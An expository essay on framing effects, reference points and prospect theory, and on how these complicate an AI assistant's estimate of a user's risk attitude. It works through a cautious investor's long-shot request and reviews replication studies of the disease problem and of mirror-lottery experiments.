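# Framing effects, reference points and the calibration of AI assistants to users' risk attitudes

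## Risk attitudes and what it means to match them

A person's risk attitude is how much average payoff they will give up to avoid, or to obtain, a spread of possible outcomes. Measurements of risk attitudes depend partly on how researchers ask the question. In a framing effect, people choose differently when only the description of the options changes. A reference point is the level from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses, and moving it can change how much risk the same person will take. Both matter for AI assistants that invest, book or plan for someone, because the assistant has to estimate from a few remarks how much risk to take on the user's behalf.

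Suppose a user opens an investing account with $10,000 and tells the assistant, "I'm cautious." The assistant stores this in a risk profile, the record of the user's risk attitude that it will act on. A month later the account has fallen to $9,000, and the user asks for a long shot that could win back the $1,000. The assistant finds a $200 bet with a one in ten chance of paying $1,200. A win would bring the account back to $10,000, a loss would leave $8,800, and on average the bet loses $80. Should the assistant follow the earlier remark or the new request?

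Published guidance from AI companies only partly resolves this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated background standards, autonomy and wellbeing among the things a model should attend to. These conflict here, because the long shot is the immediate desire, caution looks like a background standard, and the money is the user's own to lose. Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) similarly calls for models to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that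 the update includes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform that understanding. Asking is sensible, but a question's wording and starting point can affect the reply, which may be no easier to interpret than the original remark.

### Putting a number on a risk attitude

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. It doesn't depend on how widely the payoffs are spread. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but hardly anyone would treat them alike.

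Expected utility theory brings in the spread through a utility function u, which gives each amount of money x a subjective value. The decision maker averages u(x) instead of x and takes the option with the highest average. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the curve of u is concave: a shortfall hurts more than an equal surplus helps, and the person is risk averse. A straight line makes the person risk neutral and a convex curve makes the person risk seeking. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* also give a convenient one-number version:

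u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), with u(x) = log x at ρ = 1.

ρ is relative risk aversion. It is 0 for a risk-neutral person, positive for a risk-averse one and negative for a risk-seeking one. A person with this function puts the same share of wealth into a given investment whether rich or poor, and a higher ρ means a smaller share.

Two further quantities turn ρ back into dollars. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount a person finds exactly as good as the gamble, and the risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. Take equal chances of $1,000 and $2,000, with an expected value of $1,500. At ρ = 1 the utilities are the natural logarithms, 6.908 and 7.601, which average about 7.254. The amount with that logarithm is about $1,414. This person would therefore give up $86 of average payoff to be rid of the spread. Other values of ρ give other prices for the same gamble:

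| ρ | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | $1,581 | −$81 |
| 0 | $1,500 | $0 |
| 1 | $1,414 | $86 |
| 2 | $1,333 | $167 |
| 5 | $1,171 | $329 |

Rao (2020), in *Utility Theory*, approximates the premium's share of the expected value as half of ρ times the variance of the ratio of the payoff to its mean. For this gamble, that gives 5.6 percent, or $83, at ρ = 1. At ρ = 5 it gives $417, which is far too high because the approximation is accurate only for small risks.

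An assistant has to use the table in reverse, inferring ρ from the price a user gives. A user who values the gamble at $1,400 has a ρ of about 1.2, and one who values it at $1,300 has a ρ of about 2.5. A $100 drop in the user's answer therefore roughly doubles the estimate, so a modest effect of wording can cause a large error in the profile.

The premium also depends on what x includes. The calculation above counts only the payoff, as if the person owned nothing else, whereas in the MIT notes x is total wealth. If the person also has $50,000 in savings, the premium at ρ = 1 drops from $86 to about $2.40. A stored ρ means little unless the assistant also records which wealth it applies to.

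The same arithmetic applies to the long shot. If the $9,000 account is all the wealth that counts, a user with ρ = 1 would find the bet as bad as a sure loss of about $87. Only a user with ρ below roughly −8.6 would find it attractive, and a person with that ρ would turn down $1,850 in cash for the equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000. That is not believable of someone who claims to be cautious. The request makes more sense if the user is still counting from $10,000 and sees $9,000 as a loss to recover, which is how prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, would explain it. *Measuring individual risk preferences*, by the economist Catherine Eckel for IZA World of Labor, describes similar evidence from natural disasters and financial crashes. People appear risk seeking immediately afterwards, as they try to recover their losses, and become more risk averse once the outcome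 has settled.

Some pairs of choices fit no value of ρ. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Yet both decisions involve the same trade, an 11 percent chance of $1 million against a 10 percent chance of $5 million, so no utility function can produce both preferences. The economist Maurice Allais published the problem in 1953.

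Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to treat risk attitude as separate from utility. In their example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a popular restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the popular one. Nate tries for the popular restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one. An economist working with ρ would reply that Kate's utilities must differ from Nate's. On either view, an assistant that knew only the odds and how each of them ranked the restaurants could not book correctly for both.

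### Description invariance and procedure invariance

Any such number is useful only if an equivalent question would have produced the same one. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic splits this requirement in two. Description invariance means that redescribing the same options should not change the choice. Procedure invariance means that equivalent methods of eliciting a preference should reveal the same preference.

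Tversky and Kahneman write in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that description invariance is so basic that theorists usually assume it without listing it as an axiom. People still violate it. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 respondents to make two decisions together. In one, 84 percent took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 percent chance of $1,000. In the other, 87 percent took a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the popular choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. Respondents who saw the combined versions always took the better one, but 73 percent picked the worse pair when the options were not combined.

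The user in the opening case shows this pattern, being cautious about gains and risk-seeking about losses. An assistant that followed each choice separately would have bought the worse portfolio, with the user approving every step.

The classic evidence against procedure invariance comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets in 25-cent chips. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5. Both have an expected value of 9 chips, but the long shot's spread is about three times larger. Gamblers chose the two about equally often. But when they had to name a minimum selling price for each, 87 percent of those who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher. Someone profiling these people would have classed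 them as averse to spread based on their choices but fond of it based on their prices.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested whether preference reversals were ordinary circular preferences, where someone likes A over B, B over C and C over A. According to Slovic's summary, only 10 percent of the reversals were circular, while 90 percent violated procedure invariance. Economists eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but none of these conditions apply to a user filling in a form once.

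An assistant that relies on a single answer assumes that both principles hold. It assumes that the user would still have said "I'm cautious" if the options had been described differently, and that choosing from a list of gambles or naming a price would have produced the same profile. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes a training method that depends on the same assumption. The method surveys the person or company that will use a language model, fits a target utility function to the answers, uses that function to choose between pairs of options, and trains the model to make the same choices. If the survey's wording shifted the answers, the shift would carry over into every training example.

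### Three meanings of "inconsistent"

Researchers use the word "inconsistent" loosely, as Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, point out. For an assistant it helps to write a measured answer as a sum:

answer = attitude in this domain + effect of the frame + random error.

Random error covers slips, misreadings and near-indifference. It has no fixed direction, so asking again and averaging will shrink it.

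Framing shifts answers in a consistent direction. Tversky and Kahneman call such deviations "too systematic to be dismissed as random error". Averaging ten answers to the same wording therefore won't remove the shift. This shift is the framing artefact, the part of a measured risk attitude that would vanish or reverse under a differently worded but equivalent question. An assistant can detect it only by changing the wording.

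Risk attitudes that differ by domain don't need correction. Eckel imagines a conservative investor who enjoys risky sports. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, a widely used questionnaire, asks separately about health, recreation, ethics and social life, and separates investing from gambling. Averaging a person's answers across these domains would produce a profile that is wrong in all of them.

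The three are hard to tell apart in practice. Difficult questions can produce errors that lean in one direction and so look like an attitude. Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students in Innsbruck four common elicitation methods and found that the implied ranges of ρ agreed in fewer than half of the pairwise comparisons. The variation resembled what independent random draws from the observed choices would produce. Yet when the students rated how risky their choices were, their ratings tracked the differences between tasks, which carelessness alone would not easily explain. Holzmeister and Stefan also point out that the stability of preferences across methods and procedure invariance can each be tested only by assuming the other.

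Two conflicting answers are therefore not enough to show why they conflict. In the opening case, the user may be a cautious investor who likes a small gamble, or a cautious person reacting to a recent loss. The assistant could offer the same $200 bet without mentioning the missing thousand. A user who still wants it probably has a taste for gambling that the profile should list separately. If the user no longer wants it, the reference point probably explains the earlier answer, though the new answer also contains random error.

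### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is one that people report about themselves, such as "I'm cautious." A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from people's choices, ideally choices with real consequences. Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more, because people lose no money by misreporting a preference in a survey, while acting risk-averse in a paid task lowers their expected earnings.

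According to IZA World of Labor, paid choice tasks can confuse people, and survey questions predict real behaviour about as well in most settings. This weakens the case for relying on choices to measure risk attitudes. One possible reason is that "risk" means the spread of outcomes in expected utility theory but danger or the chance of a serious loss in everyday speech. A user who calls themselves cautious may not object to variance itself and may just want to avoid losing the rent money.

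Framing affects choices too. The request for a long shot is closer to a revealed preference than the remark was, because real money depends on it, but the user made it while looking at a loss. An assistant that always ranked behaviour above words would mistake that request for the user's true risk attitude.

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) treats delegation to a language model as a principal-agent problem, in which one party hands a decision to another that has different information and possibly different aims. The model never observes the user's true preferences and works from proxies such as prompts, conversation history, past behaviour and demographic data. Past behaviour becomes a doubtful proxy once the assistant trades for the user. If the assistant bought something because it misread the user's profile, and the user never objected, the purchase stays in the history as if the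 user had chosen it.

### Why acting raises the stakes

A chatbot that misjudges someone's risk attitude gives bad advice, but the person can ignore it. As Clatterbuck and colleagues note, chatbots mostly affect the world through human decisions, while agents act with little supervision. Before deciding, the person can also reconsider the question, perhaps in different words.

Many investors can now skip that pause. In September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Customers instruct the agents in plain English and can have them trade every morning when certain conditions hold, or run a strategy overnight. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for an earlier, more technical version. The agents trade from a dedicated account, and customers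 can cap the size of trades and require confirmation before each one. These limits reduce the harm an agent can do if it misjudges a customer's risk attitude, but they don't make its judgment more accurate. Robinhood maintains that hosting agents is not financial advice, and Roberts describes legal liability as unclear.

The agent may also have its own risk attitude. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested models in simulated drone navigation, emergency-room triage and market investment, and found stable risk attitudes in some of them. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which copy the user's risk attitude, from off-the-shelf tools, whose risk attitude the developer sets. An agent meant as a proxy can end up as neither if the user's profile contains only a few answers, because its behavior then depends on the model's own risk attitude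 wherever those answers give no guidance.

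## How prospect theory turns one choice into two

In prospect theory, people judge options by gains and losses from a reference point instead of by total wealth. The theory would explain the cautious user's long shot as an attempt to win back a loss. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced it in a 1979 article, and the formulas below come from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992).

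Prospect theory divides a choice into two stages. People first form a picture of their options, a stage called editing in the 1979 article and framing in the 1992 article. They then value each option as they have pictured it and choose the one with the highest value. Expected utility theory has only the second stage, since it assumes that everyone works from the same list of final outcomes.

### Editing the options

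The main step in editing is coding, where a person counts each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to the reference point. That point is often what the person has now, but it can also be an expectation or an earlier balance.

Other steps simplify the problem. Faced with an 80 percent chance of 300 and a 20 percent chance of 200, people may set aside the 200 they will get anyway and think only about an 80 percent chance of 100 more. They may also ignore whatever the options have in common, which can change their choice. Kahneman and Tversky described a game with a 75 percent chance of ending at once with nothing. Players who survived that stage would get either 3,000 for sure or an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but they had to pick before the game began. Over the whole game, that is a choice between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000. When the choice was presented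 that way, 65 percent of people took the chance at 4,000. In the two-stage version, 78 percent took the 3,000, apparently because they ignored the first stage.

Tversky and Kahneman concede that "no formal theory of framing is available". Someone therefore has to supply the reference point for prospect theory's equations, and an assistant using them would have to guess it.

### The value of a gain or a loss

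Write x for the change from the reference point. Its value is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains,
v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar counts for a little less than the one before. This produces risk aversion for gains and risk seeking for losses. The second $500 lost hurts less than the first, so a person may risk losing $1,000 for a chance to lose nothing, rather than accept a sure loss of $500. The factor 2.25 is λ, the measure of loss aversion.

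The numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. For each gamble, a computer showed seven sure amounts, then seven more in a narrower range around the point where the student had switched. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest amount rejected in the second set as the gamble's certainty equivalent. The students received $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman argued that paying people according to their choices makes little difference in tasks like these.

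In separate questions, the students said how large the possible gain would have to be for them to accept an even chance of losing a given amount. The median answer was $202 for a possible loss of $100 and $61 for a possible loss of $25. The median parameters imply about $274 for the $100 loss, so they only roughly describe even the students whose answers were used to estimate them.

### The weight of a probability

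People in the model don't multiply values by probabilities. They multiply them by decision weights, which come from the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These settings turn some common probabilities into the following weights:

| Probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a gain | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.421 | 0.712 | 0.912 |
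| Weight on a loss | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.454 | 0.775 | 0.945 |

People overweight small chances and underweight large ones, and the weight changes fastest near 0 and 100 percent, which accounts for Allais's problem. Lowering the chance of a gain from 100 to 99 percent reduces its weight by 0.088, while lowering it from 11 to 10 percent reduces its weight by only 0.009.

The 1979 version applied a weight to each probability separately. With several outcomes, that could make an option look better than another that beat it in every respect. The 1992 version, called cumulative prospect theory, avoids this by ranking the outcomes first. The weight on a gain is w(chance of doing at least that well) minus w(chance of doing better). The weight on a loss is w(chance of doing at least that badly) minus w(chance of doing worse). The value of the whole gamble is then

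V = sum of (decision weight × v(x)) over all outcomes.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the ranking with a die. You win $x if the die shows an even number x, and pay $x if it shows an odd one. Each face has a probability of 0.167, but the $6 win gets a weight of w(1/6) = 0.239, the $4 win gets w(1/3) − w(1/6) = 0.097, and the $2 win gets 0.085. The losses of $5, $3 and $1 get 0.231, 0.119 and 0.105. The gains then add up to 1.64 and the losses, after multiplying by 2.25, to −3.08. The total is −1.44, so a person with these parameters would refuse to play, although the game pays 50 cents on average.

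### The fourfold pattern

Together, the curve and the weights produce four different attitudes to risk in one person. These are the students' median certainty equivalents for gambles on $100, with the expected value in brackets:

| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | $14 ($5): risk seeking | $78 ($95): risk averse |
| Losing $100 | −$8 (−$5): risk averse | −$84 (−$95): risk seeking |

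A figure of −$8 means that the typical student would pay $8 to get rid of the gamble. The top left cell shows the attitude of someone buying a lottery ticket, and the bottom left cell shows that of someone buying insurance. At probabilities of one half or more, all 25 students were mostly risk averse about gains and mostly risk seeking about losses. Twenty-two of them showed the full pattern.

A student's risk aversion in one cell did little to predict their risk aversion in the others. Answers to the same gamble in different sessions correlated at 0.55, but the average correlation was about 0.05 between answers on unlikely gains and likely losses, or on likely gains and unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that "there is no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking". A sample of 25 is too small to settle that, but the results suggest that an assistant should ask about more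 than one cell before it stores a number for a user's risk aversion.

### One gamble from two starting points

The clearest example for an assistant is a pair of problems from the 1979 article. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine they had received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, then to choose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 on top of what they owned, then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, when a typical household took home about 3,000 a month.

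In both problems the sure option leaves a person with 1,500, and the gamble leaves them with 1,000 or 2,000 at equal odds. Yet 84 percent of the first group took the sure amount and 69 percent of the second took the gamble. If the groups were alike, at least 53 percent of people would have switched from one to the other on seeing both problems. Unlike the better-known disease problem, which describes the same deaths as lives saved or lives lost, this pair involves only money, so the formulas apply directly:

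| | Given 1,000, then gains | Given 2,000, then losses |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the sure option | 500^0.88 = 237 | −2.25 × 500^0.88 = −534 |
| Value of the gamble | 0.421 × 1,000^0.88 = 184 | −2.25 × 0.454 × 1,000^0.88 = −446 |
| Better option | sure amount | gamble |
| Sure change as good as the gamble | +374 | −408 |
| Same, in final money | 1,374 | 1,592 |
| ρ that fits this price | about 1.5 | about −1.1 |

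This is the gamble priced earlier for different values of ρ, worth 1,500 on average. An assistant that asked the first question would conclude that the user would give up 126 to avoid the gamble. If it asked the second instead, it would conclude that the same user would pay 92 more than the gamble's average value. The assistant would read either answer correctly but wrongly assume that the user was valuing final money rather than a change.

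Loss aversion does not cause this reversal. In the second problem λ multiplies the value of both options, so it drops out of the comparison, and recording λ in each user's profile would still not capture the effect. With the curvature of the value function alone, the gamble would be worth 1,455 in the first problem and 1,545 in the second, which correspond to ρ of about 0.5 and −0.5. The rest of the gap comes from the probability weights, because an even chance gets a weight of less than one half.

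λ does matter in the opening case. Counting from $10,000, the user is already down $1,000, and the $200 bet turns this into a 90 percent chance of being down $1,200 and a 10 percent chance of being level. With the 1992 parameters that is about as bad as being down $898 for sure, so the bet looks like an improvement worth $102. Counting from $9,000, the same bet is a 10 percent chance of gaining $1,000 against a 90 percent chance of losing $200. It is then about as bad as a sure loss of $77, and the user should turn it down. With λ set to 1 the user would be almost exactly indifferent. The request for the long shot therefore reveals more about where the user is counting from than about how much risk the user likes.

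### Does it replicate?

Kahneman and Tversky's original samples ranged from 64 to 141 people per question. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí, Berge and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. Everyone answered all 17 problems in shuffled order, with hypothetical amounts scaled to local household incomes. The researchers recruited about three quarters of the participants directly as unpaid volunteers and the rest through a paid online panel.

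Ruggeri and colleagues found that 94 percent of the results for individual problems replicated when they pooled data from all the countries. The theory depends more on contrasts between problems, and 12 of those 13 replicated. When they analyzed each country separately, 81 percent of the individual results and 89 percent of the contrasts replicated. The contrast between the 1,000 and 2,000 problems replicated in all 19 countries.

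All the failures to replicate involved the reflection effect, in which people switch from caution to risk seeking when gains become losses of the same size. One of those contrasts replicated in only 16 percent of countries, though in that case people had no clear preference about the gains. Effects were also weaker overall, with 77 percent smaller than in 1979.

The variation between individuals is the more useful result for an assistant. Across the contrasts, expected utility theory could account for about 44 percent of people's pairs of answers, and another 47 percent fitted only prospect theory. The most common number of prospect-theory-only pairs per person was five. An assistant that used the median parameters to correct every user would change many answers that had nothing wrong with them. It also couldn't identify the users who gave those answers by asking whether they had heard of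 loss aversion. About a third of the sample had, and this made at most a slight difference to their choices.

### Risk or difficult arithmetic

A successful replication shows that people answer this way, but not why. Oprea (2024) proposed in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* that they do so mostly because it is hard to work out what a gamble is worth, and that their answers would be much the same without any risk.

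To test this, he described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. For example, 90 boxes might hold $25 and 10 hold nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was in it. In the "mirror" version, it opened all the boxes and paid the average, a certain $22.50 in this example. Participants priced both versions by choosing between the boxes and each of a rising list of sure amounts. Someone who prices the mirror version at $18 has misjudged the value of a certain $22.50, since there is no risk to dislike.

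The 184 people in the main experiment made such mistakes in the same pattern as in their lottery answers. They overpriced mirrors with a few full boxes and underpriced those with many, and did the reverse with losses. The fourfold pattern was about 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion about 80 percent as strong. People who showed the pattern strongly in one version tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 percent showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors, as people would if it came purely from risk preferences.

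Oprea's results also bear on how an assistant should ask users about risk. He had another group name prices outright, under a rule that rewards honest pricing, instead of choosing from a list. This switch in method changed people's valuations roughly four times as much as removing the risk did. He concluded that such patterns reveal little about people's taste for risk or loss, and that policy should not accommodate them. On that view, an assistant should treat them as errors and remove them from a user's profile.

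Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025 and reached a different conclusion, which Simonsohn explained on the blog Data Colada. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median price of a mirror was its exact worth, while the median price of a lottery still followed prospect theory. Some participants also gave answers that no attitude to risk could explain, such as paying more for a 10 percent chance of $25 than for a 90 percent chance. In Oprea's data, 21 percent did so, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments.

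Simonsohn argues that confused people tend to answer near the middle of a list. On a scale from $0 to $25, the middle is far too much for a 10 percent chance and far too little for a 90 percent chance. Careless answers alone would then produce an apparent fourfold pattern in both lotteries and mirrors. They would also create a correlation between the two, since someone careless in one task is probably careless in the other.

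Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the training questions were meant to clear up confusion, and that errors fell sharply as participants worked through them. He also showed that the result depends on using medians. Among participants with no errors, average mirror prices still deviated from true worth in the direction prospect theory predicts, and their correlation with lottery prices remained about as strong. He called the median a "knife's edge" statistic for these data. Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, disputed that the medians were unstable and unrepresentative.

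The median describes a typical careful participant, who priced mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts, so something about risk itself seems to affect that person's answers. The average also includes the minority of careful participants who still mispriced mirrors, and about three quarters of their errors were in the direction prospect theory predicts. An assistant could sort its users by adding one mirror, a payment that carries no risk, to its questions. If a user undervalues the mirror, the assistant has reason to doubt that user's lottery prices too. If the user prices it correctly, the assistant doesn't have that reason for doubt, though the user's answers could still depend on the frame.

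Choosing between two options avoids the middle-of-the-list problem, because random answers only push the result towards an even split. Data Colada reports that Wu ran such an experiment and found that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors. The evidence for prospect theory was still mixed, since only about half took the 10 percent lottery.

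Random error can distort two-option choices in a less obvious way. In the 1979 article, 20 percent of participants preferred an 80 percent chance of 4,000 to a certain 3,000, but 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four. In expected utility theory, this also divides the difference in utility by four, so random error has more influence on the choice. Some of the rise from 20 to 65 percent could be noise. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) presents a test that removes this ambiguity by using pairs of choices for which expected utility theory with this kind of noise predicts identical shares.

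They also proved that gambles drawn at random cannot reveal violations of expected utility theory. If the amounts come from a continuous range, then with probability one some utility function will fit the answers, whatever people choose. They found no violations in a large public dataset of such choices. An assistant that generated its questions at random would likewise find that some utility function, however odd, fitted nearly every user, and would have no warning that a frame had affected the answers. It would have to ask deliberately matched questions to find out.

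The 1,000 and 2,000 problems are a matched pair of this kind. Their final outcomes are identical, so expected utility theory with random error predicts the same share of sure choices in both. Kahneman and Tversky found 84 percent in the first and 31 percent in the second. Careless answering would have pulled both figures towards 50 percent. The complexity account remains possible, because people may have skipped the work of adding the initial payment to each outcome. The two values of ρ would then result from that omission, whereas under prospect theory they come from a real concern with gains and losses.

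## Experiments on gain and loss wording

The best-known framing experiment changed only the wording, unlike the 1,000 and 2,000 problems, which also changed the starting payment. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it.

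One group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of these students, 72 percent chose Program A, the sure option. Another 155 students read that under Program C 400 people would die, while Program D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Of these, 78 percent chose Program D, the gamble.

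A and C are the same program, and so are B and D, so the two majorities appear to violate description invariance. Prospect theory predicts both majorities from the curvature of its value function.

### How large the effect is

Later studies usually find the effect, at a little over half its original size. Researchers often report it as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, or as h, a similar measure for percentages. The 1981 result works out at an h of about 1.05. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, collects the later estimates:

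| Evidence | Effect size |
|---|---|
| 1998 meta-analysis, about 30,000 participants | 0.31 |
| 2018 update, corrected for publication bias | 0.52 |
| Many Labs replication project, 2014 | 0.60 |
| Survey in 49 countries, over 100,000 participants | 0.61 |

Correcting for publication bias raised the estimate, although it should have lowered it if journals had been rejecting failed experiments. The Many Labs figure needs no correction because the project counted every result. An effect of 0.60 is roughly equivalent to 36 percent of one group taking the gamble and 64 percent of the other.

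The effect also appears in many versions of the problem. A 2022 study varied the subject (human lives, animals, crops or an investment), the size of the stakes, the probabilities and the layout, and found an average gap of about 26 percentage points. Prospect theory's fourfold pattern implies that the effect should reverse at low probabilities, but according to Kühberger, a 1999 meta-analysis found no such reversal.

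Other kinds of positive and negative wording have weaker effects. Messages that stress the benefits of acting and messages that stress the drawbacks of not acting differ in persuasiveness by only about 0.10. In one meta-analysis, describing a food by its good or bad attribute, such as percent lean or percent fat, shifted people's attitudes by 0.82 but their intentions by only 0.05. If investments work the same way, a fund's description may affect how users say they feel about the fund more than it affects their willingness to buy it.

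At least one study clearly failed to replicate the effect. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) put the problem to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020, asking them to imagine setting their own state's coronavirus policy when lifting all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. The gap between the saving and dying versions was about 5 points and not statistically significant. The data were about three times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did.

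The details of the study don't support the explanation that people resist framing when a decision feels real. Among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of the disease, the gap was about 20 points, though with so few people that could be chance. Gaines also compared his result with 11 estimates from six other articles that repeated the experiment in 2020, and most were at least as large as the Many Labs estimate. His wording is another possible explanation. The saving version described saving "200 of those 600 people", which makes it easier to notice the other 400. He doubts that this is the main reason, because the results for the dying version differed most from those of 1981.

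### The half-described option

The most serious objection to the original experiment is that it describes only part of the outcome of Programs A and C. Program A's description mentions the 200 people saved but not the 400 who die, and Program C's mentions the 400 who die but not the 200 who live. Both versions of the gamble include both possible outcomes. Students in the saving group therefore compared a purely good description with a mixed one, while those in the dying group compared a purely bad description with a mixed one.

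In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) discusses the possibility that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, since some of the other 400 might survive too. Program A would then be better than the gamble on average. Similarly, if people took "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, Program C would be worse than the gamble on average. A person who switched between the sure option and the gamble would be responding to different facts, and would not have violated description invariance.

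Anton Kühberger and Carmen Tanner showed in 2010 that the framing effect depends on which parts of the gamble are stated. They gave 558 people four environmental problems modelled on the disease problem. With the standard wording, 30 percent took the gamble in the positive version and 61 percent in the negative one. When they left out the part of the gamble in which nothing is saved, or nothing lost, the gap disappeared, with 52 and 48 percent taking the gamble. When they left out the other part instead, the gap grew, to 23 and 78 percent. Zhou, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 Chinese participants in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) and confirmed the main findings.

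Prospect theory has trouble explaining why deleting the zero outcome from the description changes people's choices, since it gives that outcome a value of zero. Fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account, explains this better. According to this theory, people mostly ignore the numbers and compare the gist of the options. In the saving version, the gist is "some people are saved" against "some are saved or none are", which favours the sure option. In the dying version, it is "some die" against "some die or none do", which favours the gamble. Without the "none", both options have the same gist, so people have no reason to prefer either.

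Michael DeKay and Shiyu Dou tested the possible combinations of option descriptions together in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024). A description can include an option's good outcome, its bad outcome or both, so two options give nine combinations in the saving frame and nine in the dying frame, or 81 ways to compare the frames. Across 906 online participants and 521 students, these differences in content explained much of the variation in people's choices. But a considerable effect remained when the information was the same in both frames, which was unexpected given earlier studies. The evidence for complete descriptions came from only 97 people.

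DeKay therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, whose gender, race, region and income closely matched the census. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, always with the same combination of descriptions. He also varied which option came first. The table gives the percentage of choices in which people took the gamble:

| Outcomes given for the sure option | Outcomes given for the gamble | Saving frame | Dying frame | Gap |
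|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 36.7 | 52.2 | 15.5 |
| both | good | 43.9 | 64.2 | 20.3 |
| bad | good | 62.0 | 82.3 | 20.3 |
| good | both | 23.8 | 25.5 | 1.7 |
| both | both | 25.0 | 34.9 | 9.9 |
| bad | both | 35.2 | 47.5 | 12.3 |
| good | bad | 11.3 | 20.7 | 9.4 |
| both | bad | 17.9 | 28.3 | 10.4 |
| bad | bad | 20.9 | 29.6 | 8.7 |

The two frames give matching information in every row, and seven of the nine gaps between them were statistically significant. The classic disease problem combines frames from different rows, with 23.8 percent in the fourth and 47.5 percent in the sixth, a gap of 23.7 points (effect size about 0.50). With complete descriptions, the gap is 9.9 points (effect size about 0.22). Incomplete descriptions account for a little over half of the classic effect in this sample.

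Other mismatched pairs can produce very different results. Comparing the lowest figure in the saving column with the highest in the dying column gives a gap of 71 percentage points. Comparing the highest saving figure with the 20.7 percent in the dying column gives a gap of 41 points in the opposite direction.

The choice of which outcomes to describe in an assistant's questions matters more than the choice between saving and dying words. Within the saving frame alone, the share of people taking the gamble ranged from 11 to 62 percent depending on which outcomes were described. That range is about five times the difference between saving and dying words when the descriptions were complete. If an assistant tells a user "this option protects $7,500 of your $15,000" and then describes both outcomes of the alternative, it influences the answer by not mentioning that the other $7,500 would be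 lost. Describing both outcomes of both options easily fixes that part of the problem.

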